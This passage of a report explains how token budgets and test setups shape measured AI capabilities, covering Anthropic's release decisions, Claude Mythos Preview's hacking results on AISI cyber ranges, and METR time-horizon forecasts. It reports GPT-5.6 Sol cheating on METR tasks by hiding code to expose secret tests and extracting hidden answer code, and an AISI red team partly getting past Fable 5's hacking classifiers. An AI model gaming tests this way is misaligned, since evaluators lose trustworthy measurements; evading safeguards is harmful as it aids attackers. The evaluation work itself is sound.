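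Anthropic based its decision that Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Eleven thought the model was unlikely to replace an entry-level researcher even after three months of better scaffolding. Three thought it likely, and two thought it was already possible. When Anthropic asked those five to clarify their answers, each either turned out to have had an easier or different threshold in mind, or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic then reported that none of the 16 believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher.

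Anthropic had good reason to ask, because some of the five had given answers that seemed inconsistent. But it describes no similar follow-up with the eleven who had said no, and questioning only the other five again could only increase the number of noes. All 16 also worked for Anthropic, whose release of the model depended on the answer. Anthropic called the case for ruling out this capability more tenuous than for any earlier model. As with Opus 4, it took a precaution without deciding that the model had crossed the threshold, this time by preparing a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

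### What later assessments still rule out

Anthropic replaced its policy on 24 February 2026. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes the new version as relying less on rule-in and rule-out thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. To assess biological risk in Mythos Preview, which it withheld from general release, Anthropic still used expert red-teaming, two uplift trials and some automated tests.

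The assessments now use two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. Anthropic could not rule out a similar capability in Opus 4. A CB-2 model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as a CB-1 model, but *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic still found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use the model for this purpose. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the next version, Mythos 5.1, does have CB-1 capabilities, so it no longer presents the lower level as only a precaution for its strongest models.

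Anthropic still rules out CB-2, but for Mythos 5 it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That is close to the wording of the old ASL-4 threshold, which concerned substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes. Under the policy that governed Opus 4, Anthropic would have had to treat Mythos 5 as over that threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. Anthropic's description suggests that it would have struggled to show this.

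## Claude Mythos Preview: how the token budget changed the measured cyber capability

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to make generally available. The model was a large improvement on Claude Opus 4.6 in many areas, but Anthropic withheld it mainly because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company thought the risk from new biological weapons would have stayed low even after a general release, though it was very uncertain about this. Its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model, so the decision did not depend on a score crossing one of that policy's thresholds.

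### Why Anthropic withheld the model

The most important evidence came from real software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it.

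Some standard tests had become too easy. Mythos Preview solved all 35 exercises from one public set on each of its ten attempts, so those exercises could no longer distinguish it from a stronger model. On CyberGym, where a model has to reproduce a known flaw from a short description, it scored 83%, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also asked models to turn known crashes in an old version of Firefox into working attacks. Mythos Preview succeeded in about 71% of 250 trials, while Claude Opus 4.8, a later model that Anthropic did release, succeeded in 9%.

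The Firefox score overstates what the model could do to a real user, because Anthropic left out some of the browser's defences and almost every success relied on the same two bugs. But Anthropic also ran its hacking tests at the default effort level with extended reasoning switched off, which may have lowered the model's scores, although the model had a separate tool for writing out its thoughts.

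Anthropic gave access to eleven named launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It promised them up to $100 million in usage credits to find and fix flaws before attackers could use similar models. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that the company was adding about 150 organisations.

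Some people thought that Anthropic was exaggerating. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, one of their arguments was that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, and GPT-5.5's launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This is a fair objection to treating Mythos Preview as unique, but weaker evidence that the model was harmless, since serious attacks may take time to carry out or come to light.

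### Two simulated networks

AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with planted weaknesses, to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack rather than just find a flaw. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network and has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Another, "Cooling Tower", imitates an industrial control system.

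*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne et al., 2026) tested seven models released before Mythos Preview on both ranges. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o averaged 1.7 steps on The Last Ones and Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. Anyone who can pay for more tokens can use a larger budget without any particular technical skill, whereas fine-tuning requires suitable data and some expertise.

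AISI then gave an early version of Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens per attempt. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It did not complete Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the result doesn't show how well it could attack the industrial equipment. Its average on The Last Ones was still rising at 100 million tokens, and AISI expected a larger budget to raise it further.

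AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview did better, completing The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts are too few to measure these rates precisely. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a true success rate of 45% on The Last Ones, their success counts would still differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. Cooling Tower is better evidence of a change in what AISI could establish, because even one genuine success shows that a model can do the task. A safety assessment based only on the early version would have missed this capability.

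The token budget mattered even more. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed The Last Ones on a budget under 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million tokens would have recorded no complete attack by any model, including both versions of Mythos Preview.

A smaller test budget would probably not have changed Anthropic's decision, because the company already had evidence from real software. It could change the decision of a developer that relies on test scores alone. It would also have changed what AISI could tell the British government, from "this model can sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network by itself" to "no model can complete this attack".

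### Capability as a curve

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them from AISI, studied how common this problem is. They ran six models on five tests of software work, mathematics, medicine and academic knowledge. They also used existing AISI results for ten models on 71 short hacking exercises and for five models on The Last Ones. The study covers twelve models released between April 2025 and April 2026.

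The researchers changed the usual test setup in three ways. They raised the token budget to between 5 million and 30 million tokens on the five main tests. When a long run filled the model's memory, they replaced the older part of the run with a summary written by the model so that it could continue. They let the model submit up to 999 answers per run, but stopped the run if it kept submitting essentially the same answer. They did not tailor the scaffold to each test, so the results are a minimum for what a more determined team could get.

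They then recorded when each run first reached its best score. Let $s_i$ be the best score in run $i$, which is 1 for a solved task and 0 for an unsolved one, and let $\kappa_i$ be the number of tokens the model had used when it first got that score. The cumulative success curve is

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \, \mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$$

where $N$ is the number of runs and $\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$ equals 1 if the model reached its best score within $t$ tokens and 0 otherwise. $S(t)$ is therefore the score that the tester would have reported with a budget of $t$.

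Suppose a model makes five attempts at a task. It succeeds after 3 million, 12 million and 40 million tokens and fails the other two times. A tester with a budget of 10 million tokens per attempt reports a 20% success rate, and one with a budget of 50 million reports 60%. The second tester can also calculate the success rate at any smaller budget without rerunning the test, as long as the token limit doesn't change how the model works through the task.

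To check whether the curve has levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues looked at the last doubling of the budget. If $B$ is the largest budget tested, the growth remaining there is

$$g = \frac{S(B) - S(B/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

Dividing by 0.301, which is $\log_{10} 2$, converts the gain from one doubling into a gain per tenfold increase. If the score rises from 54% at 25 million tokens to 60% at 50 million, $g$ is 6 / 0.301, or about 20 points per tenfold increase. The researchers treated anything below 1 point as weak growth.

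By this measure, all ten models were still improving on the short hacking exercises when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, was stuck at a low level, and the newer version of Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high one. The token budget was probably no longer the main obstacle for that version of Mythos Preview in that scaffold.

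A flat curve is easy to misread when a task counts only as solved or unsolved. If a tester stopped at 10 million tokens and counted only complete attacks on The Last Ones, every model would score zero and have a $g$ of zero. The curve would seem to have reached its maximum, although some models could succeed with more tokens. AISI avoids this by also counting the steps completed, which shows progress before the first full success.

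### Which tests gain from more tokens

McFadyen and colleagues compared results at each test's usual published token budget with results at their own larger budget. Where published budgets varied, they used the highest as the baseline. Some budgets grew much more than others, so the last column below gives the average gains in points per tenfold increase in tokens.

| Test | Usual budget | Larger budget | Average gain, points | Gain per tenfold increase, points |
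|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (work on real software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

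TerminalBench scores rose only slightly with more tokens, mainly because testers already give models a generous budget on it. The budget grew by only about a third, and relative to that increase, the score was climbing nearly as fast as on FrontierMath. At 10 million tokens, all six models' scores were still growing faster than the researchers' cut-off for weak growth.

The two large gains varied between models by about as much as their averages. The FrontierMath estimate is also imprecise because the researchers used only twelve of its problems. Each problem is worth more than 8 points, so the average gain is between one and two extra problems per model.

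AISI's summary of this research reports a much larger gain for software, with performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro improving by about 25% when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The figures are compatible because they cover different ranges of token budgets. For SWE-Bench Pro the ranges don't overlap, since AISI's comparison ends at 10 million tokens and the table starts at 16 million. Most of the gain comes before 16 million, so a tester who stops there misses very little of the model's ability, while one who stops at 1 million misses much of it. The figures can't be compared more closely because AISI doesn't specify whether the 25% is a relative increase or a number of points.

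HealthBench scores hardly changed as a single run got longer. But splitting the same total budget into ten separate attempts raised the share of tasks where at least one answer met a set standard from 50% to 78%. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same split raised the share solved from 42% to 61%. Someone would still have to pick the good answer, so an ordinary user might not get the full benefit. Even so, a flat curve for one long run doesn't rule out gains from extra computing.

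### Why hacking needs such large budgets

More tokens help most when a model can check its work and recover from mistakes. A model can run the code it writes, and when attacking a network it can check whether its last step worked, but it gets no such feedback when answering a medical question.

AISI also compared its short hacking exercises with METR's software tasks and found that the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task takes millions, and a week of work takes billions. Tasks vary widely around this trend, but the 30 million tokens needed for a 20-hour attack fit it. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the most important for a safety decision.

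A token budget large enough for one generation of models may be too small for the next. METR's GPT-4 agents stopped improving before 500,000 tokens. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by AISI and the security company Irregular, explains that many earlier models lost track of what they were doing or couldn't recover from errors, so extra tokens mostly added cost. Models from about November 2025 onwards could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. They solved around 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

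McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved by solving harder tasks and by solving them more consistently from one run to the next. They did not always use fewer tokens. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of individual tasks, depending on the test. On average, though, comparing models at a small fixed token budget makes a new model look closer to an old one than it is, which also affects estimates of how fast time horizons are growing.

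### Does telling the model whether it is right inflate the score?

In half of their main runs, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was correct. Real users often can't do that, because someone who asks a hard question usually doesn't know the answer. A test that lets the model keep guessing until it is right may therefore overstate how useful the model would be to them.

The other half of the runs test this objection, because in these runs the model learned only that its answer had been saved. Without feedback, the gain from a larger budget on Humanity's Last Exam fell from 15.5 points to 8.3. On FrontierMath it hardly changed, from 11.9 points to 11.4. On TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, feedback made almost no difference to the gain beyond the usual budget.

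Even the scores without feedback are generous, because a run counted as solved if any of its answers was right, including one that the model later replaced with a wrong answer. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most tests. HealthBench scores fell the most, because models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. SWE-Bench Pro scores did not fall. In a small trial, having another model choose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some tests.

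All the hacking results come from runs with feedback, so they can't be compared directly with runs without it. The objection is weaker for hacking, because an attacker usually knows whether an attack has worked. AISI also told the models only whether they had finished the task, with no hints about partial progress.

The lack of anyone defending the networks is a more serious reason to think the hacking scores are too high. The model started with access to the networks, and the tests did not penalize it for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks, but AISI could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

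AISI later built a third range, "Doing Life", which adds basic protections such as antivirus software on every machine but still has no active defenders. By June 2026 no model had completed it, though the best attempts reached step 21 of 23.

### What a rising curve means for a release decision

In the decision rule $S + G + E < T$, the measured score $S$ depends on the budget. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, part of $G$ has to cover what people could get by spending more. A rough estimate of that part is

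$$G_{\text{tokens}} = g \, \log_{10}\!\left(\frac{B_{\text{attacker}}}{B_{\text{test}}}\right)$$

where $B_{\text{attacker}}$ is the number of tokens an attacker could afford per attempt and $B_{\text{test}}$ is the number the tester used.

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. Suppose the threshold is 25%, and the developer tests at 2 million tokens and adds 10 points for further elicitation. The total of 15% is below the threshold, so the model passes, although an attacker with 50 million tokens would succeed 30% of the time. If the developer had measured the slope, which is about 18 points per tenfold increase in tokens, the formula would have given a $G$ of 25 points and the model would have failed.

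This works only if the slope stays the same. AISI found that success on its hacking tasks rises by about the same amount each time the budget doubles, but that can't continue forever. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds diminishing returns and an eventual plateau for models from every period it examines. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, METR researcher joelbkr writes that METR does not yet know where the limits are. Large software projects that can be split into parts seem to benefit more from larger budgets than other tasks do.

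The slope can also lead to underestimates of what a model can do with a larger budget, as the zero scores for complete attacks on small budgets show. AISI is working on ways to predict large-budget results from smaller runs. Until such methods are reliable, a developer whose model is near a threshold has good reason to pay for the larger test.

MIRI's analysis estimates that a model trained with a tenth as much compute needs about 25 times as much compute at use to perform equally well. By this estimate, a tenfold increase in tokens improves performance about as much as a roughly fivefold increase in training compute, which is more than the fourfold increase that called for a new assessment under Anthropic's former policy. The ratio varies from task to task.

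McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve of performance against token budget, because a well-funded group could pay for the largest budgets, while results at small budgets better indicate what a casual attacker would achieve.

### What attackers can afford

An amateur could pay for a run with a limit of 50 million tokens. AISI's runs with that limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Much of what a long run consumes is the model rereading its own earlier work, which companies charge for at a steep discount. At the November 2026 prices in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, 100 million tokens would cost $4,000 if they were all new output and $20 if they were all stored text that the model was rereading. Testing is expensive because evaluators repeat many tasks many times, which an attacker with one target doesn't have to do.

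Irregular proposed a better measure for an attacker, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that work. If ten attempts cost $60 each and three succeed, each success costs $200. The cost per success is very high at small budgets, where almost nothing works. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the remaining runs are stuck. Testers can use the lowest point to judge whether an attack makes economic sense.

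Falling prices let attackers buy more tokens per attempt, and so succeed more often, even if the model stays the same. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview in April 2026. By November it was charging $8 and $40 for Fable 5.2, a later model, so the same money bought about three times as many tokens. In AISI's example, someone who could afford 16 million tokens per attempt at the old price would succeed about 21% of the time. At the new price they could afford 50 million tokens and would succeed 30% of the time.

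An attacker can't simply buy this from Anthropic, because Fable 5.2 passes many hacking requests to a weaker model. The price matters more for models without such safeguards, especially open-weight models. If open-weight models trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months, as estimates cited by Casper and colleagues suggest, the best of them would match Mythos Preview between October 2026 and April 2027. A developer can't recall published weights, so it has to set $G$ for future token prices as well as today's.

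### From Mythos Preview to the 5.2 models

Anthropic said in April that it hoped eventually to offer models of this class widely, once it had better safeguards. It released one for general use on 9 June 2026, less than three months after it had considered no existing safeguards sufficient (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

Anthropic released the same weights to vetted partners as Claude Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, and to the public as Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 has classifiers that detect hacking requests and, in most of Anthropic's products, redirect them to Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 did somewhat better than Mythos Preview on most of Anthropic's hacking tests, and it produced a working attack in 88% of the Firefox trials. Because the underlying model was at least as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld, the decision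 to release Fable 5 depended on the safeguards.

These safeguards affect how useful a large token budget is to an attacker. On one set of tests, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. An attacker whose run ends that early gains little from a model whose performance is still improving at 100 million tokens. A long attack also has to avoid triggering the classifiers throughout, so getting past them once is not enough. AISI's red team got answers to single hacking questions within a few hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model to complete several steps of an attack, but not yet to complete long tasks reliably. The team was still working on this when Anthropic released the model, so its result is a lower bound on what attackers could achieve.

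AISI also tested early versions of Mythos 5 with the safeguards off. These versions completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, the same as the newer Mythos Preview, but did not complete Cooling Tower. AISI again noted that higher token limits would probably have improved the results.

The system card for Mythos 5 doesn't present its own hacking results as curves. Its test of attacks on the engine behind the Chrome browser, for example, has a single limit of 300 turns. Anthropic did vary another part of the elicitation in that test by having the scaffold prompt the model to continue when it stopped early, but this raised the average only from 10.4 to 10.8 of the 16 stages. Stopping early was evidently not much of a problem, but this result doesn't show what 600 turns would have added.

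Anthropic used the same two-part release for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September. Because the model was better at hacking, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the classifiers and accepted that they would block some harmless requests. It still let all users look for flaws in source code, which helps defenders but can help attackers too. The system card lists four tests of hacking capability and has no separate section for AISI's ranges, so readers can't follow progress on The Last Ones from one card to the next.

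In November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to the public and offered Mythos 5.2 to security professionals who pass its verification programme. Anthropic's product page lists a score of 76% for Mythos 5.2 on CyScenarioBench, a hacking test on which Mythos 5.1 scored 62%. Unless otherwise noted, the scores on that page use each model's highest effort setting. That setting is better elicitation than the default effort Anthropic used for Mythos Preview's hacking tests, but a score at a single setting doesn't show whether 76% is close to the model's limit or would keep rising with a larger budget.

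## AI time horizons: how the test budget changes the forecast

A tester who suspects that a token budget was too small for one model can rerun the test with a larger budget. A forecast is harder to correct because it relies on scores from many models over several years, and a larger budget would have raised some of those scores much more than others. AISI has estimated time horizons at two budgets on the same kind of hacking task, and comparing them shows how large the resulting error can be.

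### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR introduced time horizons in March 2025. To measure a task's length, it pays skilled professionals to attempt the task, usually about four times in total, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in 1, 2 and 4 hours, the task counts as 2 hours long. When too few people succeed, METR uses an expert's estimate instead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR did this for 29% of its 228 tasks.

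An AI agent then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve relating its success to the length of the task:

$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $p(t)$ is the probability that the agent completes a task of length $t$, $\alpha$ is larger for more capable agents, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance of success the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. If $\alpha$ is 4.9, $\beta$ is 0.7 and $t$ is in minutes, the 50% horizon is $2^7$, or 128 minutes, and the 80% horizon is about 32 minutes.

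The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that the agent has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. METR's example is GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

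To get a trend, METR plots the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fits an exponential curve:

$$H(m) = H_0 \cdot 2^{m/d}$$

$H_0$ is the horizon at the start, $m$ is the number of months since then, and $d$ is the doubling time. METR first estimated $d$ at about seven months for models from 2019 to 2025.

Forecasts are very sensitive to $d$. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits a forecast she made in January 2026, when Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra thought progress might have sped up and guessed 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. Five weeks later, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and Cotra concluded that her forecast was much too conservative.

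Later that January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* put the doubling time at 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. At those rates, Cotra's starting point of five hours in November 2025 would grow to roughly 40 or 110 hours by the end of 2026. The forecasts differ only because they fit the trend to different sets of models.

### AISI's estimates with a small budget

AISI uses this method for its short hacking exercises and reports the 80% horizon. It estimated in November 2025 that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Going from one hour to eight takes three doublings, or 24 months at the first rate and about 14 at the second.

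Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. In May, AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend.

With any single model left out, the 4.7-month estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks over roughly the same period.

But AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task, and it knew from its tests on simulated networks that this was too few. It kept the cap on the short exercises partly so that it could compare new models with older ones.

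The other reason was that the tasks had become too easy. AISI can find the length at which success falls to 80% only if a model fails often enough, and without the cap the newest models rarely failed. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks estimated to take over eight hours. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them and always solved the sixth once AISI removed the cap.

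The cap of 2.5 million tokens therefore made the test harder without requiring new tasks. This is a sensible way to keep comparing models, but it changes what the horizon means. AISI estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 16 minutes, meaning that the model would complete 80% of similar 16-minute tasks with that token budget and a simple scaffold. AISI did not claim that 16 minutes was the model's upper limit.

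### What a larger budget did to the estimates

In July 2026, AISI published time horizon estimates for test budgets of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens. The larger budget raised the frontier horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

The larger budget also made progress look faster. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. The cap had hidden more of the newer models' ability, because they make better use of extra tokens.

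The sevenfold difference at the frontier is approximate. In May, the longest task in AISI's set was 12 hours, so unless AISI has since added longer ones, the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation. AISI also used a penalised fit, which discourages extreme curves. This helps when a model rarely fails, but it makes the estimate depend partly on the penalty.

The 2-hour estimate is also puzzling, because Mythos Preview solved all of the longest tasks under the same cap. The estimate may be low because the curve covers all the tasks, so failures on shorter ones reduce the horizon, and successes on only six long tasks do little to offset them.

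### How late a forecast could be

Suppose a test always understates the horizon by a factor of $k$, and a forecaster wants to know when models will reach a horizon of $T$. The measured trend gives

$$m_{\text{forecast}} = d \log_2\!\left(\frac{T}{H_0}\right)$$

but the real starting point is $kH_0$, so models get there at

$$m_{\text{actual}} = d \log_2\!\left(\frac{T}{kH_0}\right)$$

Subtracting the second from the first leaves

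$$\text{delay} = d \log_2 k$$

With $k = 7$ and $d = 4.7$ months, the forecast is about 13 months late. The calculation is illustrative; AISI has not corrected a forecast this way. The delay does not depend on the target $T$ as long as $k$ is constant.

If $k$ grows with each new model, the slope is wrong too, and the delay gets longer as the target gets further away. Take a target of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work:

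| Assumption | Horizon now | Doubling time | Months until 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The small-budget trend is right | 2 hours | 4.7 months | 30 |
| The test understates every model sevenfold | 14 hours | 4.7 months | 17 |
| The trend is also 60% steeper | 14 hours | 2.9 months | 10 |

In the last row, the small-budget forecast is 19 months late instead of 13. The 2.9-month figure is a rough assumption, because AISI's 60% covers the past year's models while the 4.7-month figure covers a longer period. A horizon of 160 hours is also far beyond anything AISI has measured.

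A delay of this size can use up all the time available for preparation. Suppose a government needs 12 months to strengthen its networks and relies on the small-budget forecast of 30 months. It starts work in month 18, but if the second row is right, the capability arrived in month 17.

A developer can sometimes act faster. Anthropic released Fable 5 with new safeguards only nine weeks after withholding Mythos Preview, but it already had classifiers to build on and controlled access to the model. People who maintain old software or public infrastructure can't protect it by adding a classifier to someone else's model. Open-weight models are also thought to trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months, which is less than the 13-month error, so anyone could download a model with similar capabilities before the date when the first closed model was forecast to have them.

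The formula applies only if the forecaster means the same thing by $T$ as the people preparing for it. If a government decides to act when models reach a 2-hour horizon at 2.5 million tokens, the trigger and the trend use the same budget, and there is no delay. The mistake is using a trend measured at 2.5 million tokens to predict what someone could do with 50 million, which even an amateur can afford.

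### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR checks whether models had enough tokens, so AISI's correction shouldn't be applied to METR's estimates. In June 2026, however, METR had trouble measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because it caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested in ReAct, its simple scaffold.

METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's horizon depended on what METR did with such runs:

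| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure may give too low a horizon, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it had found no shortcut. Counting it as success gives the model credit for finding the answer instead of doing the work. Leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks METR most needed. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

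The choice among the three estimates affects a forecast about as much as the token budget did. At a doubling time of 4.2 months, going from 11.3 to 71 hours takes 11 months (2.7 doublings), and going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes 19 months. Closing the loopholes and rerunning the tasks would be better than choosing an estimate, although the model might find new loopholes.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research. It did not think the model could fully automate AI research or met OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. METR based these conclusions on other benchmark scores OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That may be enough to judge one release, but forecasters can't use the conclusions as evidence that the trend is continuing, because METR partly assumed that it was.

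OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says it did not change any conclusions because of the review, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Too few long tasks

METR had been running short of difficult tasks for months. Its January 2026 update increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number estimated to take humans at least eight hours from 14 to 31. But METR had timed humans on only five of those 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the expanded set as nearly saturated.

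When METR tested Opus 4.6 that month, the 95% confidence interval for its time horizon ran from about 5 to 66 hours. According to Cotra's essay, the model solved 14 of the 19 software-engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May, METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

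Adding tasks can change the estimated trend as well as its uncertainty. METR's January update shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. The two sets of tasks overlapped heavily, but METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. It had also re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, so the two trends were based on slightly different sets of models.

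The human times are another source of error. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* without treating those times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less reliable. A systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and including failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

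This supports the doubling time but not the dates. By the formula above, a constant error of a factor of 2.3 moves a forecast by about five months in either direction when $d$ is 4.2 months. ErnestScribbler also could not test whether METR had given the hardest tasks to its most skilled people. If it had, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short and the newest models' horizons too low compared with those of older models, so progress would be faster than the trend indicates.

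Nguyen and Fithian question whether every doubling of the time horizon represents the same amount of progress. They estimated how difficult each of METR's tasks was for AI models and compared that with how long the task takes humans. Tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were all about equally difficult. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they see no reason why the roughly straight-line relationship between difficulty and human time found elsewhere in the data should continue for longer tasks. They also think it will be difficult to extend the method beyond the longest tasks available, which take about 30 hours. The 160-hour forecasts above depend on the straight-line relationship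 continuing.

METR's newest assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, says the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse when the work required judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, but its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

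Earlier estimates were so noisy because there were too few long tasks, and the longer tasks should reduce that shortage. A program can't check the answers to the open-ended tasks, so people have to decide what counts as success.

### One budget or a whole curve

The argument for a fixed budget is that scores from different conditions can't be compared. *CT0* (2026), which introduces an AI model for cybersecurity, points out that if the budget is undisclosed, a score on the hacking test Cybench measures the budget as much as the model. OpenAI has reported whether its models solve such exercises within 12 attempts, while Anthropic has reported scores with extended thinking. Neither kind of result should be plotted on the same chart as a score from one attempt at a fixed budget.

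*CT0* accepts the scores from more generous testing as "legitimate upper bounds for risk governance", but they are still lower bounds on what a model can do. They are more useful for risk governance than a score from a single low-budget attempt.

But a low cap on the test budget also hides part of the difference between new models and old ones. The comparison is fair in that both had the same budget, but it only shows how they perform at that budget, and most forecasters are asking a broader question.

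With the full curves that McFadyen and colleagues recommend, readers can still compare two models at any budget in the tested range, as long as every model gets the same wide range. Forecasters can also pick the budget that fits their question.

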